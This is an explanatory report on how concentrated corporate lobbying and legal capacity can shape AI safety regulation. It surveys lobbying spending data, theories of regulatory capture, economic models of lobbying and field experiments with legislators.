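# How concentrated legal and lobbying capacity affects technology regulation

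## What legal and lobbying capacity is and where it can change a rule

Lobbying means persuading lawmakers and officials to write, change or drop a rule. Companies, trade associations, unions, universities and campaign groups all do it. Much of it is useful, since officials seldom know an industry as well as the people who work in it. Technology rules attract a great deal of lobbying because a few words in a statute can decide whether a company has to redesign a product or delay its release. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have long studied what happens when one side can afford far more lobbying than the other. The same question now arises over safety-oriented AI rules, which impose legal duties such as testing, published safety plans, incident reports or audits to prevent serious harm from AI systems.

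Lobbying capacity is the money, staff, contacts and expertise that an organisation can use to influence lawmakers and officials. A company with enough of it can send someone to a committee office on the day a draft comes out and have an engineer explain by phone that evening why a clause will not work. Legal capacity is the money, lawyers and experience that an organisation can use to challenge, interpret or defend rules in court and before agencies. Capacity is concentrated when a few organisations on one side of an issue hold most of it. Wealth alone does not make capacity concentrated, because two rich companies may want opposite things from the same bill. Capacity is also different from influence, since an organisation can spend heavily and still lose, and sometimes it spends heavily because it is already losing.

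### The path of a testing duty

Suppose a US state legislator wants a law covering any company that trains an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. Before release, the company would have to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It would have to send the results to a state agency, and each breach would carry a penalty of up to $10 million. The requirements would start in January 2028.

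Before anyone drafts a bill, the legislator has to decide that the subject belongs on the agenda. Researchers, safety groups and journalists can bring the risk to her attention, and companies can tell her that their voluntary tests already deal with it. An opponent who succeeds at this stage leaves little trace, because there is no record of unwritten bills. If she goes ahead, her staff and the legislature's drafting lawyers write the bill, perhaps from model language supplied by an outside group. Few legislative offices employ anyone who could choose the computing threshold without help.

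Legislators then amend the bill in committee and in each chamber. Lobbyists on every side propose wording, often at short notice, and an organisation that cannot read each new version in time cannot influence it. The governor can then sign or veto the bill, and in some states can negotiate changes in return for signing it. Companies and safety groups write to governors, as do federal officials who oppose state rules.

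After a bill is signed, fewer people usually follow it, and the decisions become more detailed. The agency has to define what counts as a test under the law. The US procedure for this is called notice and comment. An agency publishes a draft rule, takes written comments and must consider them before issuing the final rule. States have their own versions. Anyone may comment, but writing a long technical submission takes staff. The rule may also refer to a technical standard for the method of testing. Committees of specialists write these standards, sometimes over years, and a large employer can spare an engineer for that work more easily than a civil-rights group can.

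Legal capacity becomes relevant when an agency enforces the rule. Agency staff choose whom to investigate, and the company's lawyers answer demands for documents, argue that the model falls outside the law, or negotiate a settlement. Meanwhile, lobbyists can return to the legislature, which sets the agency's budget. Finally, a company or trade association can ask a court to strike the rule down, and a judge may suspend it during the lawsuit. The state's lawyers defend the rule, and outside groups can file briefs for either side.

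These stages make it harder to change whatever law is already in place. The duty's opponents can stop it at any one of several points before it is signed into law. Its supporters have the advantage after that, because a repeal has to pass through the same chambers.

Opponents need not kill the duty outright, however. A change to any of seven parts of it will weaken it.

| What changes | Example from the imagined testing duty |
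|---|---|
| Coverage | Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to test. |
| Duties | Companies must publish a testing policy but need not run the tests. |
| Trigger | A wholly new model requires a test; a major update no longer does. |
| Enforcer | The state attorney general loses the power to bring cases. |
| Penalty | The maximum fine falls from $10 million to $1 million. |
| Start date | The duty begins in 2030 instead of 2028. |
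| Override | A federal law bars states from enforcing testing duties. |

The word "weakening" describes the text without judging whether the change is good or bad. An exemption for small developers may save them a large cost with little loss of safety, and a delay may give a standards committee time to finish its work. The Digital Omnibus, a European Commission package that amends several EU digital laws, delayed the EU's AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*. Override has a longer history in the United States, where lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law. Carpenter and Moss (2014) write in their edited collection, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, that two federal banking regulators used preemption in the 1990s and early 2000s to free federal thrifts and national banks from state mortgage laws.

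### Who holds the capacity now

Organisations that lobby the US federal government report their spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review of the filings by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). That was 22 per cent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

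These sums are approximate. POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, gives $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.2 million for OpenAI and $1.25 million for Nvidia in that quarter, a total of $4.42 million. Companies and the lobbying firms they hire file separate reports, and adding the two together gives a higher total, which may explain the gap. This also makes the comparison with Meta rough.

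A lobbying filing lists subjects without showing how much was spent on each. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Meta's first-quarter filing covered data privacy, encryption and children's online safety as well as AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) gives a narrower estimate, that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The companies' aims also differ. Anthropic's second-quarter subjects included AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. The industry's total spending is therefore a poor measure of the opposition to any one rule.

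Counting lobbyists is a better way to compare the sides than using the dollar totals. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) searched federal disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 lobbyists who had worked on these subjects at least once in 2025, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. They also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, since clients often share a lobbyist. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings (82 per cent), and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients for the remaining 1,094. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, 91, and every one of the top 30 clients was a corporation or a corporate trade group.

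The 82 per cent figure counts a pairing the same whether the lobbyist spent one afternoon or the whole year on AI, and the search behind it misses lobbyists who wrote "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centres. Corporate clients also do not all take the same side. They include hospital suppliers, retailers and arms makers, and software and services companies made up only 1,448 of the pairings. Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, blames the surge in lobbyists in its study for holding back federal law, but a head count cannot establish that. The count does show that a congressional office hears about AI from corporate representatives far more often than from anyone else, unless the other lobbyists are unusually active.

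Comparable budgets for consumer, civil-rights and AI safety groups are hard to find. The safety side does have large donors. Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and has ties to three election committees, says it has raised $80 million, and $20 million of that came from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But money for elections doesn't show how much a group spends on lobbying. In the states, Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that the safety groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other. Secure AI Project does not publish its donors.

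Organisations that lobby in Brussels declare their annual budgets in the EU Transparency Register. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, have published totals that cover different sets of these organisations. Their 2025 total of €151 million a year covers all 733 digital-industry groups on the register (TechCentral.ie, 2025), up from €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). Their 2026 total of €73 million covers only the 23 largest technology companies and associations, each of which declares at least €1 million (LobbyControl, *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League*, 2026). The lower 2026 total therefore doesn't mean that spending fell, and the budgets of the largest declarers had in fact grown by 57.8 per cent since 2020. Meta declares at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million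 and Apple €8 million.

The register is voluntary and contains many errors. Registrants report their spending in bands, such as €100,000 to €199,999, and LobbyControl uses the bottom of each band, which lowers its totals. LobbyControl also suspects that many companies under-report. Yet when the two groups complained about the 2025 data, the resulting changes totalled €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million were additions. The rest were reductions and deleted entries.

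Since September 2021, charities and other non-commercial bodies have had to declare their whole budget and main funders instead of a lobbying budget, so a charity's figure includes its entire payroll while a company's covers only lobbying costs. Access is easier to compare. LobbyControl reports that 138 people attended five workshops that the Commission held while drafting the Digital Omnibus, and counts 114 companies and nine civil society organisations there. Attendance shows who had the chance to speak, but not whose arguments persuaded the drafters.

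A good deal of capacity appears in none of these totals:

- US federal filings do not cover lobbying in state legislatures, where several AI safety laws began.
- Fees for lawyers who sue a regulator, or who advise a client on how to read a new duty, are not lobbying costs.
- Companies fund think tanks. LobbyControl gives the example of the Center for Data Innovation, which it describes as funded by Big Tech and which urged the Trump administration to fight EU laws.
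- Public relations can pass for independent opinion. Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI" in the name of European businesses, and LobbyControl found that at least a third of its supporters worked for Meta, took its money or had a close partnership with it.

The EU register defines lobbying broadly enough to include some of this indirect work, while US filings mostly leave it out. Large companies can probably pay for more of this work than their critics can, though nobody knows how much more. Safety groups also pay for research and publicity.

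### When weakening counts as capture

Critics often call a weakened rule a case of regulatory capture, meaning that a regulated industry has lastingly shifted regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter and Moss think people make this charge far too easily, and they set a strict test for it. Whoever alleges capture should first give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn. They should then show that policy moved away from that baseline and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they must give evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

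Evidence of motive or benefit does not meet this test. A rule can suit an industry by accident, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of serving the public well. One of the most quoted pieces of evidence in the field fails for a related reason. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to share the railroads' views. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records a prediction by an interested man. It does not show whether the commission later behaved that way.

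Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce a regulation's benefit, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Early theorists worried about industries that obtained regulation to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms make a rule less strict or less costly than the statute or the public interest requires. This form most resembles the seven changes in the table. The definition of capture can also extend to safety activists who value safety more than the public does.

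Firms rarely write down an intention to defeat the public interest, so a test that requires proof of that intention may miss real cases. Carpenter and Moss accept this, but answer that false diagnoses are currently much more common than missed ones. Choosing a baseline for the public interest is at least as difficult. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. By analogy, that works for the imagined testing duty once the governor has signed it. If the agency then let companies skip the test, and the companies' emails showed that they had planned this, the charge of capture would be strong. While the bill is still in committee, there is no statute to serve as the baseline, so a critic of an amendment needs another one, such as an estimate of the harm that the tests would prevent, which the amendment's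 sponsors can dispute.

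## Economic models of lobbying and what they predict

A claim that an industry has captured its regulator needs a plausible account of how the industry's spending could have changed a rule. Economists and political scientists have developed several models that start from assumptions about what companies, voters and officials want, and predict who will lobby, whom they will approach and what they will get. The same evidence can support one model and contradict another. One model implies that a powerful company will sometimes ask for a stricter rule.

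### Why small groups organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it, contrary to common belief. He assumed that group members are rational and self-interested, and that those who contribute nothing still enjoy whatever the group wins. Each member then has a reason to let the others contribute.

Suppose a campaign costs $5 million and would save a group $60 million. If ten equal firms share the saving, each gains $6 million, so any one of them would rather pay for the whole campaign than go without it. If 60,000 people share the saving equally, each gains $1,000. An equal share of the cost would be only about $83 per person, but one person's contribution hardly changes the campaign's chances, so everyone keeps their money.

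Large groups can still organise if they compel people to join or sell them something useful. The American Medical Association offered doctors journals and help with malpractice suits, and Olson considered its political power a by-product of those services. Most industries don't need to compel or entice members in this way because they contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in the US metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

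A single industry should therefore do well on narrow questions such as a tariff or a tax loophole, where it is often the only organised party. Business as a whole should do less well, because it is a large group, and large groups have trouble getting their members to pay. Olson pointed to the National Association of Manufacturers, which spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still could not prevent laws it opposed.

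There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, while a testing requirement would protect millions of people. Olson's theory fits this contrast well. It fits AI safety groups less well, since many of their donors are not seeking private gain, and Olson thought his theory was of little use for studying philanthropic groups. One rich donor who cares enough can also pay for a campaign alone, as one large firm can.

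### A contest over one rule

A simple model called a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock, quantifies Olson's argument. Suppose a company would save $100 million if the imagined testing duty failed, and a group of residents would gain $10 million if it passed. Each side chooses its spending without seeing the other's choice, and neither gets its money back. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

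Let x be the company's spending and y the residents'. The company's expected net gain is 100·x/(x+y) − x. It should keep spending until one more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by one unit, which happens when 100·y/(x+y)² = 1. The same reasoning for the residents gives 10·x/(x+y)² = 1. Together, these equations give 100y = 10x, so the company spends ten times as much as the residents. Its chance of winning is therefore 10/11, or about 0.91.

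Suppose the residents' 10 is instead spread over ten people who do not coordinate. Each has a stake of 1, so a resident who adds a unit to the campaign pays its full cost and gets a tenth of the benefit. Her condition is 1·x/(x+y)² = 1, where y is the total from all ten. The company's condition stays the same. Together, the two conditions give x = 100y, and the company's chance rises to 100/101, or 0.99, although the residents' combined stake has not changed.

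The same equations give the amounts spent. The last two rows of the table below show the same calculation for a public with twice as much at stake as the company.

| Who opposes the company | Company spends | Opponents spend | Company's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group with a stake of 10 | 8.26 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Ten people with 1 each | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| One group with a stake of 200 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 0.33 |
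| 2,000 people with 0.1 each | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.999 |

When the public has 200 at stake and acts together, the company loses two-thirds of the time. If the same public is divided, the company almost always wins and spends very little. Low lobbying spending can therefore mean either that a company hardly cares about a rule or that nobody is opposing the company.

The exact figures depend on the assumed link between spending and winning. If the higher spender always won, the company's chance in the first row would be 0.95. The model also gives both sides an equal start and treats their dollars as equally effective. A company has an easier task than this when it is defending existing law in a legislature where bills can be stopped at many points.

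### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something industries buy from political parties with votes and resources. The state can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can profit from those powers through subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler expected a powerful industry to prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because newcomers would soon claim a share of any subsidy. In his account, most voters lose too little from any one measure to find out about it. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

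Stigler's own statistics gave his theory only modest support. He predicted that US states would license an occupation earlier where it had more members and where more of them lived in large cities. He tested both factors for 11 occupations, and only nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant. He admitted that the results were not robust. Carrigan and Coglianese argue in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he exaggerated the power of business and that his evidence does not rule out public-interest explanations.

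Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, replaced the captured regulator with one who balances competing groups. As Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* explains, this regulator tries to maximise political support, whether as votes or campaign money. She keeps relaxing a rule as long as she gains more support from producers than she loses from consumers. The model therefore predicts that industry will get part of what it wants, and less when consumers organise or the harm becomes easier to see.

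In a later essay for ProMarket (2021), Peltzman distinguishes the creation of a regulation from its operation, which matters for safety-oriented rules. Industries resisted the consumer reforms of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s. But once those laws existed, the same industries usually played a prominent part in what the agencies did.

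He also describes a case he saw while on the White House staff. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, killed a plan to deregulate trucking and railways because truckers and their union had frightened so many members. Four years later, as president, Ford revived it. Inflation had made lower prices politically attractive, and railway losses were costing Congress billions. The plan became law within about five years, and the lobby that had seemed unbeatable fell apart. So a lobby's record on an issue is a poor guide to what will happen after a crisis.

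### Contributions as bids

*Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) models this balancing as an auction over trade policy. Each organised industry tells the government how much it will contribute under each possible set of tariffs, and each offer is the best response to the others. The politicians then choose the policy that maximises a weighted sum of total contributions and the welfare of all voters. The model predicts that organised industries will get protection at the expense of unorganised ones. If every voter belongs to an organised group, the offers cancel out and the government chooses free trade, although it still collects the contributions. In this model, policy therefore depends more on how concentrated lobbying is than on its total amount.

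The more weight a government gives to voters' welfare, the less contributions can change its policy. *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, by the economists Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi, estimated this weight from 1983 data on US trade barriers. The pattern of protection fitted the model's basic predictions, but the government valued a dollar of welfare 50 to 88 times as highly as a dollar of contributions.

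Suppose a government gives net public welfare 50 times the weight it gives contributions, and an exemption from the testing duty would save a company $100 million but cost everyone else $101 million. The net loss is $1 million, so the company must offer at least $50 million, which is worthwhile because it would save more than that. If everyone else would lose $103 million, the company would have to offer at least $150 million, which is more than it would save, so it would not pay. On these estimates, contributions can buy a policy that moves money from one group to another, but seldom one that causes a large net loss.

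The auction differs greatly from real lawmaking. Song (2008), in a paper on agenda-setting with the same title as the original, *Protection for Sale*, objects that lobbies in the model in effect set the agenda and offer a payment for every possible policy, and that the model omits the legislative process.

### Tullock's puzzle

If political contributions bought policy, companies should be giving far more than they do. Tullock raised this problem in 1972, when US campaigns cost about $200 million and the government decisions supposedly at stake were worth hundreds of billions. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the gap remained in 2000. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties that year, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. The most extreme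 case was sugar, where, if earlier estimates were right, $192,000 of contributions in 1985 secured more than $5 billion for the industry over five years.

Companies would not leave such high returns unexploited for long. Yet only 4 per cent of contributions from political action committees to congressional candidates came near the legal limit, and 40 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had no such committee.

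Ansolabehere and his co-authors think that most political giving is a form of consumption. About 21 million Americans gave an average of $115 each in the 2000 election, and they can hardly have expected a personal return. They gave as people give to a cause they like, and they gave more when they had more income.

Contributions may also buy little influence. In *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, an earlier version of the paper, the same economists reviewed previous studies and found that only one in four supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. The link between contributions and votes nearly disappeared once they accounted for lasting differences between legislators and between their constituents. For example, a senator from a sugar-growing state who receives money from a sugar company would vote in the company's favor without it.

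Other answers depend on bargaining power. If many politicians compete for money from a few donors, the donors can buy policy cheaply, but that doesn't explain why more companies don't donate. If instead a committee chair can threaten companies with hostile rules, they may pay just to be left alone, and large sums will change policy very little. Spending may also be low because, as in the contest model, a side with disorganised opponents has no need to spend much.

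These figures also predate super PACs, which emerged in 2010 and can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Hall and Deardorff (2006) point out in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that interest groups were already spending over a billion dollars a year on lobbying Congress, more than their contributions and independent election spending combined. Most lobbying money pays for people who give officials information and do work for them.

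### Advice from an interested expert

Informational models assume that the official knows less than the lobbyist. The official wants a good policy, or at least one that voters will like, while the lobbyist wants a particular policy whatever the facts. The official therefore has to work out when to believe the lobbyist.

Suppose the legislator drafting the testing duty would exempt minor updates to a model if testing them were extremely expensive. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is. The company would gain $6 million from the exemption whether or not testing is that expensive, so it will complain about the expense either way, and she learns nothing from the complaint. But suppose a convincing engineering study costs $2 million if the company's claim is true and $8 million if it is false, because good evidence for a false claim is hard to produce. The company will then pay for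 the study only if the claim is true, so she can trust the study.

But if the exemption were worth $10 million, the company could afford the study even if its claim were false, so the study would be weaker evidence. An opponent who can afford its own engineer would help the legislator, as would a company lobbyist who doesn't want to lose a good reputation.

Lobbying can improve a rule in this model, and it can push the rule in either direction. It should matter most on technical points where the official is unsure. Concentrated capacity does harm because some facts are never gathered. The legislator can discount what the company tells her, but if no safety group can pay to study the risk from minor updates, she will not hear about that risk. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that volume can also be a problem, because an agency may not have time to read everything it receives.

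Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If they were mainly trying to persuade, we would expect them to spend it with undecided legislators.

### Free staff work for allies

Hall and Deardorff built their model around that fact. They make five assumptions:

- A legislator has to work at an issue to influence it.
- Her time and staff are limited.
- She cares about several issues at once.
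- She cares about some of them more than others.
- A lobbyist specialises in a few issues and so has more time and knowledge to spend on each.

In Hall and Deardorff's model, a lobbyist helps a legislator do more of what she already wants to do, without trying to change her opinions. Hall and Deardorff call this help a subsidy and compare it to a matching grant, because the legislator's office has to put in its own time to get it. If a lobbyist hands over a finished speech on AI, the legislator's aide saves an afternoon and may spend it on housing policy. If the lobbyist instead offers to develop an AI amendment with the aide, each hour the aide spends on AI achieves more than before, so the office moves hours to AI from other issues.

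We should therefore expect lobbyists to concentrate on their strongest and most effective allies, ignore opponents and seldom approach the undecided. Lobbying should affect what allies do, such as drafting amendments or organising other members, before it changes any votes. A study that compares contributions with votes could miss this effect completely. Groups with no election money should also get access if their research is good, which is encouraging for small safety organisations. But these groups must already have allies in the legislature, and an industry with many more lobbyists can support many more allies.

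The same help may work after a law has passed. Hall and Miler (2008) apply the model to legislators who contest an agency's decisions, which takes time and usually brings little reward. If lobbyists do much of the work, more legislators will have time to intervene.

The habit of lobbying friends does not prove the subsidy model, though. Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, warns that researchers often cannot tell who was a friend before the lobbying began, and that rival theories could also explain the pattern. *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (Ellis and Groll, 2019) combines the theories by letting both the lobby and the policymaker gather information and pay for policymaking. In this model, the lobby sometimes chooses to give a subsidy, and the policymaker sometimes manoeuvres it into giving one.

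Few of these models cover the courts. De Figueiredo and de Figueiredo (2002) note that theories of lobbying leave out the chance to challenge a policy afterwards. Yet the threat of a suit from a party that is often in court, which the legal scholar Marc Galanter called a repeat player, may change a rule before anyone files.

### When a large firm wants a stricter rule

The models so far assume that a firm wants less regulation. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from an increase in its own costs if its rivals' costs rise by more. The rivals raise prices, cut output or close, and the firm gains if the extra revenue this brings it exceeds its own added costs.

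Suppose a testing requirement costs every AI developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. A developer with $1 billion in revenue can afford that. Four smaller developers, each with $50 million in revenue and $5 million in profit, would lose money and close. If the large developer wins $150 million of their $200 million in sales at a 10 per cent profit margin, it gains $15 million, which is $5 million more than it spends on testing. It then has a financial reason to support the requirement even if it doubts that the tests do any good.

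Stigler found an early example in the trucking rules of the 1930s. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound payload if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, weight limits were lower where railway hauls were short and trucks were a greater threat to the railways. Limits were also higher where roads were better, as a highway engineer would recommend. A Cato Institute article on environmental rules describes similar conflicts between producers of low- and high-sulphur coal.

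A rule can burden small companies more than large ones even when its purpose is sound. Peltzman notes that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small ones can, and that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects AI-specific laws to entrench large technology companies in the same way, and prefers to rely on general law such as liability for harm. Whether today's AI safety rules serve large developers is disputed.

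The mechanism depends on how the rule treats small firms. If the duty covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the four small companies in the example pay nothing and the large one gains nothing. Legislators often favour small firms. Stigler reports that under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

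A company may support a rule because it believes the rule is needed or because the rule would burden its rivals, so its support alone does not reveal its motive. Its position on exemptions is better evidence. A developer that wants to burden smaller rivals should oppose an exemption for companies below a revenue threshold, while one that mainly wants safety has less reason to oppose it if small developers pose little risk.

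### Issues that the public ignores

A company should have more success lobbying when few voters are watching, whatever outcome it seeks. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper made this argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), using corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, under governments of both the left and the right. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians had little to gain from mastering it and deferred to the managers' expertise. Much of the work took place in specialist committees and informal talks, where lobbying capacity matters most.

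When the public starts to care about an issue, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and expertise is worth less. This implies that, with the same budget, a company should do better on an obscure definition than on a question that leads the news. The prediction is hard to test in practice because the outcome can also affect attention. A company may keep an issue quiet because it is winning, and its opponents may go to the press because they are losing. Attention also does not always favour a stricter rule, since voters may come to care more about prices or jobs than about safety.

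### Predictions to compare with the evidence

Most of these models are consistent with a lower fine or a later start date, so a weakened rule is not enough to show which model is right. Researchers can learn more from whom the lobbyists met, whether policymakers changed their votes or their effort, and whether large and small firms asked for different things.

| Model | When money should matter | Direction | Main stage |
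|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action | A few firms have large stakes and their opponents are scattered | Towards the organised side | Agenda and narrow amendments |
| Contest | One side coordinates and the other does not | Towards the side that spends more | Any stage with two opposing sides |
| Regulation as something industries obtain | Voters find the issue too small to study | Towards existing firms, often through limits on entry | Drafting and agency decisions |
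| Regulator balancing support | Neither side's support is overwhelming | A compromise that shifts with public pressure | Agency decisions |
| Contributions as bids | Some groups bid, others cannot, and the net harm is small | Towards the groups that bid | Drafting and votes |
| Informational lobbying | The official is unsure and only one side can afford research | Either way, and sometimes towards a better rule | Committee work and agency rulemaking |
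| Legislative subsidy | Allies in office lack time and staff | Towards what those allies already wanted | Amendments and oversight of agencies |
| Raising rivals' costs | Compliance costs fall harder on small firms | Stricter, with fewer exemptions | Drafting of thresholds and duties |
| Quiet politics | The public is not paying attention | Towards organised business | Specialist committees, standards and agency rules |

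## Field experiments with legislators and their staff

Depending on the model, a lobbyist changes a legislator's mind, helps her do what she already wanted, or has no effect. Records of meetings and votes cannot easily show which model is right, because lobbyists choose whom to meet.

Lobbyists choose whom to visit, so comparing the votes of legislators they visited with the votes of those they didn't can overstate or understate the effect of the visits. Suppose an AI company's lobbyists visit 20 of the 100 members of a state legislature, and 18 of those 20 later vote to exempt minor updates from the testing duty, compared with 30 of the other 80. If the lobbyists picked those 20 because they had opposed similar duties before, all 18 might have voted for the exemption anyway. If the lobbyists instead visit 20 firm opponents of the exemption and win over five, the visits look useless because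 only a quarter of the legislators they visited support it.

Researchers can avoid this selection problem by having a lobbyist choose at random which legislators to visit. Before the first visit, the legislators chosen and those not chosen then differ only by chance, so a large difference afterwards is probably due to the visits. A test of this kind in real politics is called a field experiment.

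### Donors get more senior meetings

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman used random assignment to test whether political donors get better access to Congress. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In each of 191 congressional districts, the group found about a dozen of its members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting. The 191 representatives all belonged to one party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

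CREDO then emailed each office to ask for a meeting. The emails to 64 offices, chosen at random from sets of similar offices, described the visitors as donors. The emails to the other 127 described the same kind of people as constituents. The emails were otherwise identical and never suggested that the visitors had given to that particular representative.

| Most senior person who agreed to meet | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
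|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The differences in the second and third rows are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 and p = 0.005). Chance is a more plausible explanation for the first row (p = 0.07), and the last row shows no clear difference. So the word "donors" mainly changed who came to the meeting, and had little effect on whether the office agreed to one. The exact ratios are uncertain because few offices offered a senior meeting (12 of the 64 "donor" offices and 7 of the 127 others).

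Kalla and Broockman could not tell why the offices responded this way. Staff may have hoped for a donation, or feared that the visitors would fund an opponent. They may also have assumed that donors know more about policy or care more about the bill. Groups without donors are at a disadvantage whichever explanation is right. It is not known whether the better meetings helped the bill. Only nine representatives cosponsored it during the experiment. The proportion was the same in both experimental groups, and some of the nine had never answered the email.

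### Briefings that changed nothing

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists who gave randomly chosen state legislators factual research on pending bills and budget items. In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature briefed legislators in their offices on bills to help veterans. In the other three experiments, which concerned funding for colleges and students in a northern state, the lobbyists sent research by email or post and asked legislators to tweet their support.

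| Experiment | Lobbyist | Legislators | Measure of support | Without the briefing | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, 2016 | Citizen advocate | 81 | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| North, 2016 | A college's own lobbyist | 210 | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| North, 2017 | The same lobbyist | 206 | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| North, 2018 | President of a college trade association | 196 | Tweeting | 0% | 0% |

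None of the differences is statistically significant. The margins of error in the first three experiments rule out a gain of more than about three percentage points, so the researchers did not miss a large effect.

The 2016 and 2017 experiments in the north tested only what a research sheet added to a request to tweet. Every legislator received the request, so the experiments cannot show what the request itself achieved. In 2018 the control group heard nothing from the lobbyist, but nobody in either group tweeted, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of a request. The northern experiments also left out party leaders, and the last one left out important committee leaders too, so they did not test the legislators who matter most to a lobbyist. In 2016 the leaders were left out because the college's lobbyist had to contact them regardless of the random assignment.

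In the southern legislature, a nonpartisan member of staff gave some legislators the same information as the veteran had. Those legislators cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills, ten percentage points more than the control group. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust staff more than outside advocates, which fits the informational models, in which an official discounts advice from someone with an interest in the outcome. But two bills that were already popular had by chance been assigned disproportionately to the staff member. Once the researchers allowed for this, the gain shrank to four points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could be due to chance. An experiment with the same staff member a year earlier found a gain of about five points, so there may well be a real effect.

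### Lobbying over a meal

In *Social Lobbying* (2022), the political scientist Christian Grose and three co-authors, one of them a partner in a lobbying firm, tested whether the location of a lobbying meeting matters. A lobbying firm randomly divided the members of the California legislature into three groups. It asked members of the first group to meet in their Capitol offices, asked members of the second to meet in a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and to say so on social media.

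The restaurant meetings increased legislators' public support, but the office meetings made no clear difference. The researchers' summary, Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*, reports a gain of more than 25 percentage points over either of the other groups. Camp and colleagues report 12 points. The smaller figure may be an average over everyone the firm invited, and the larger one an estimate for those who attended. If so, fewer than half of the invited legislators attended, which seems inconsistent with the summary's statement that a high proportion accepted.

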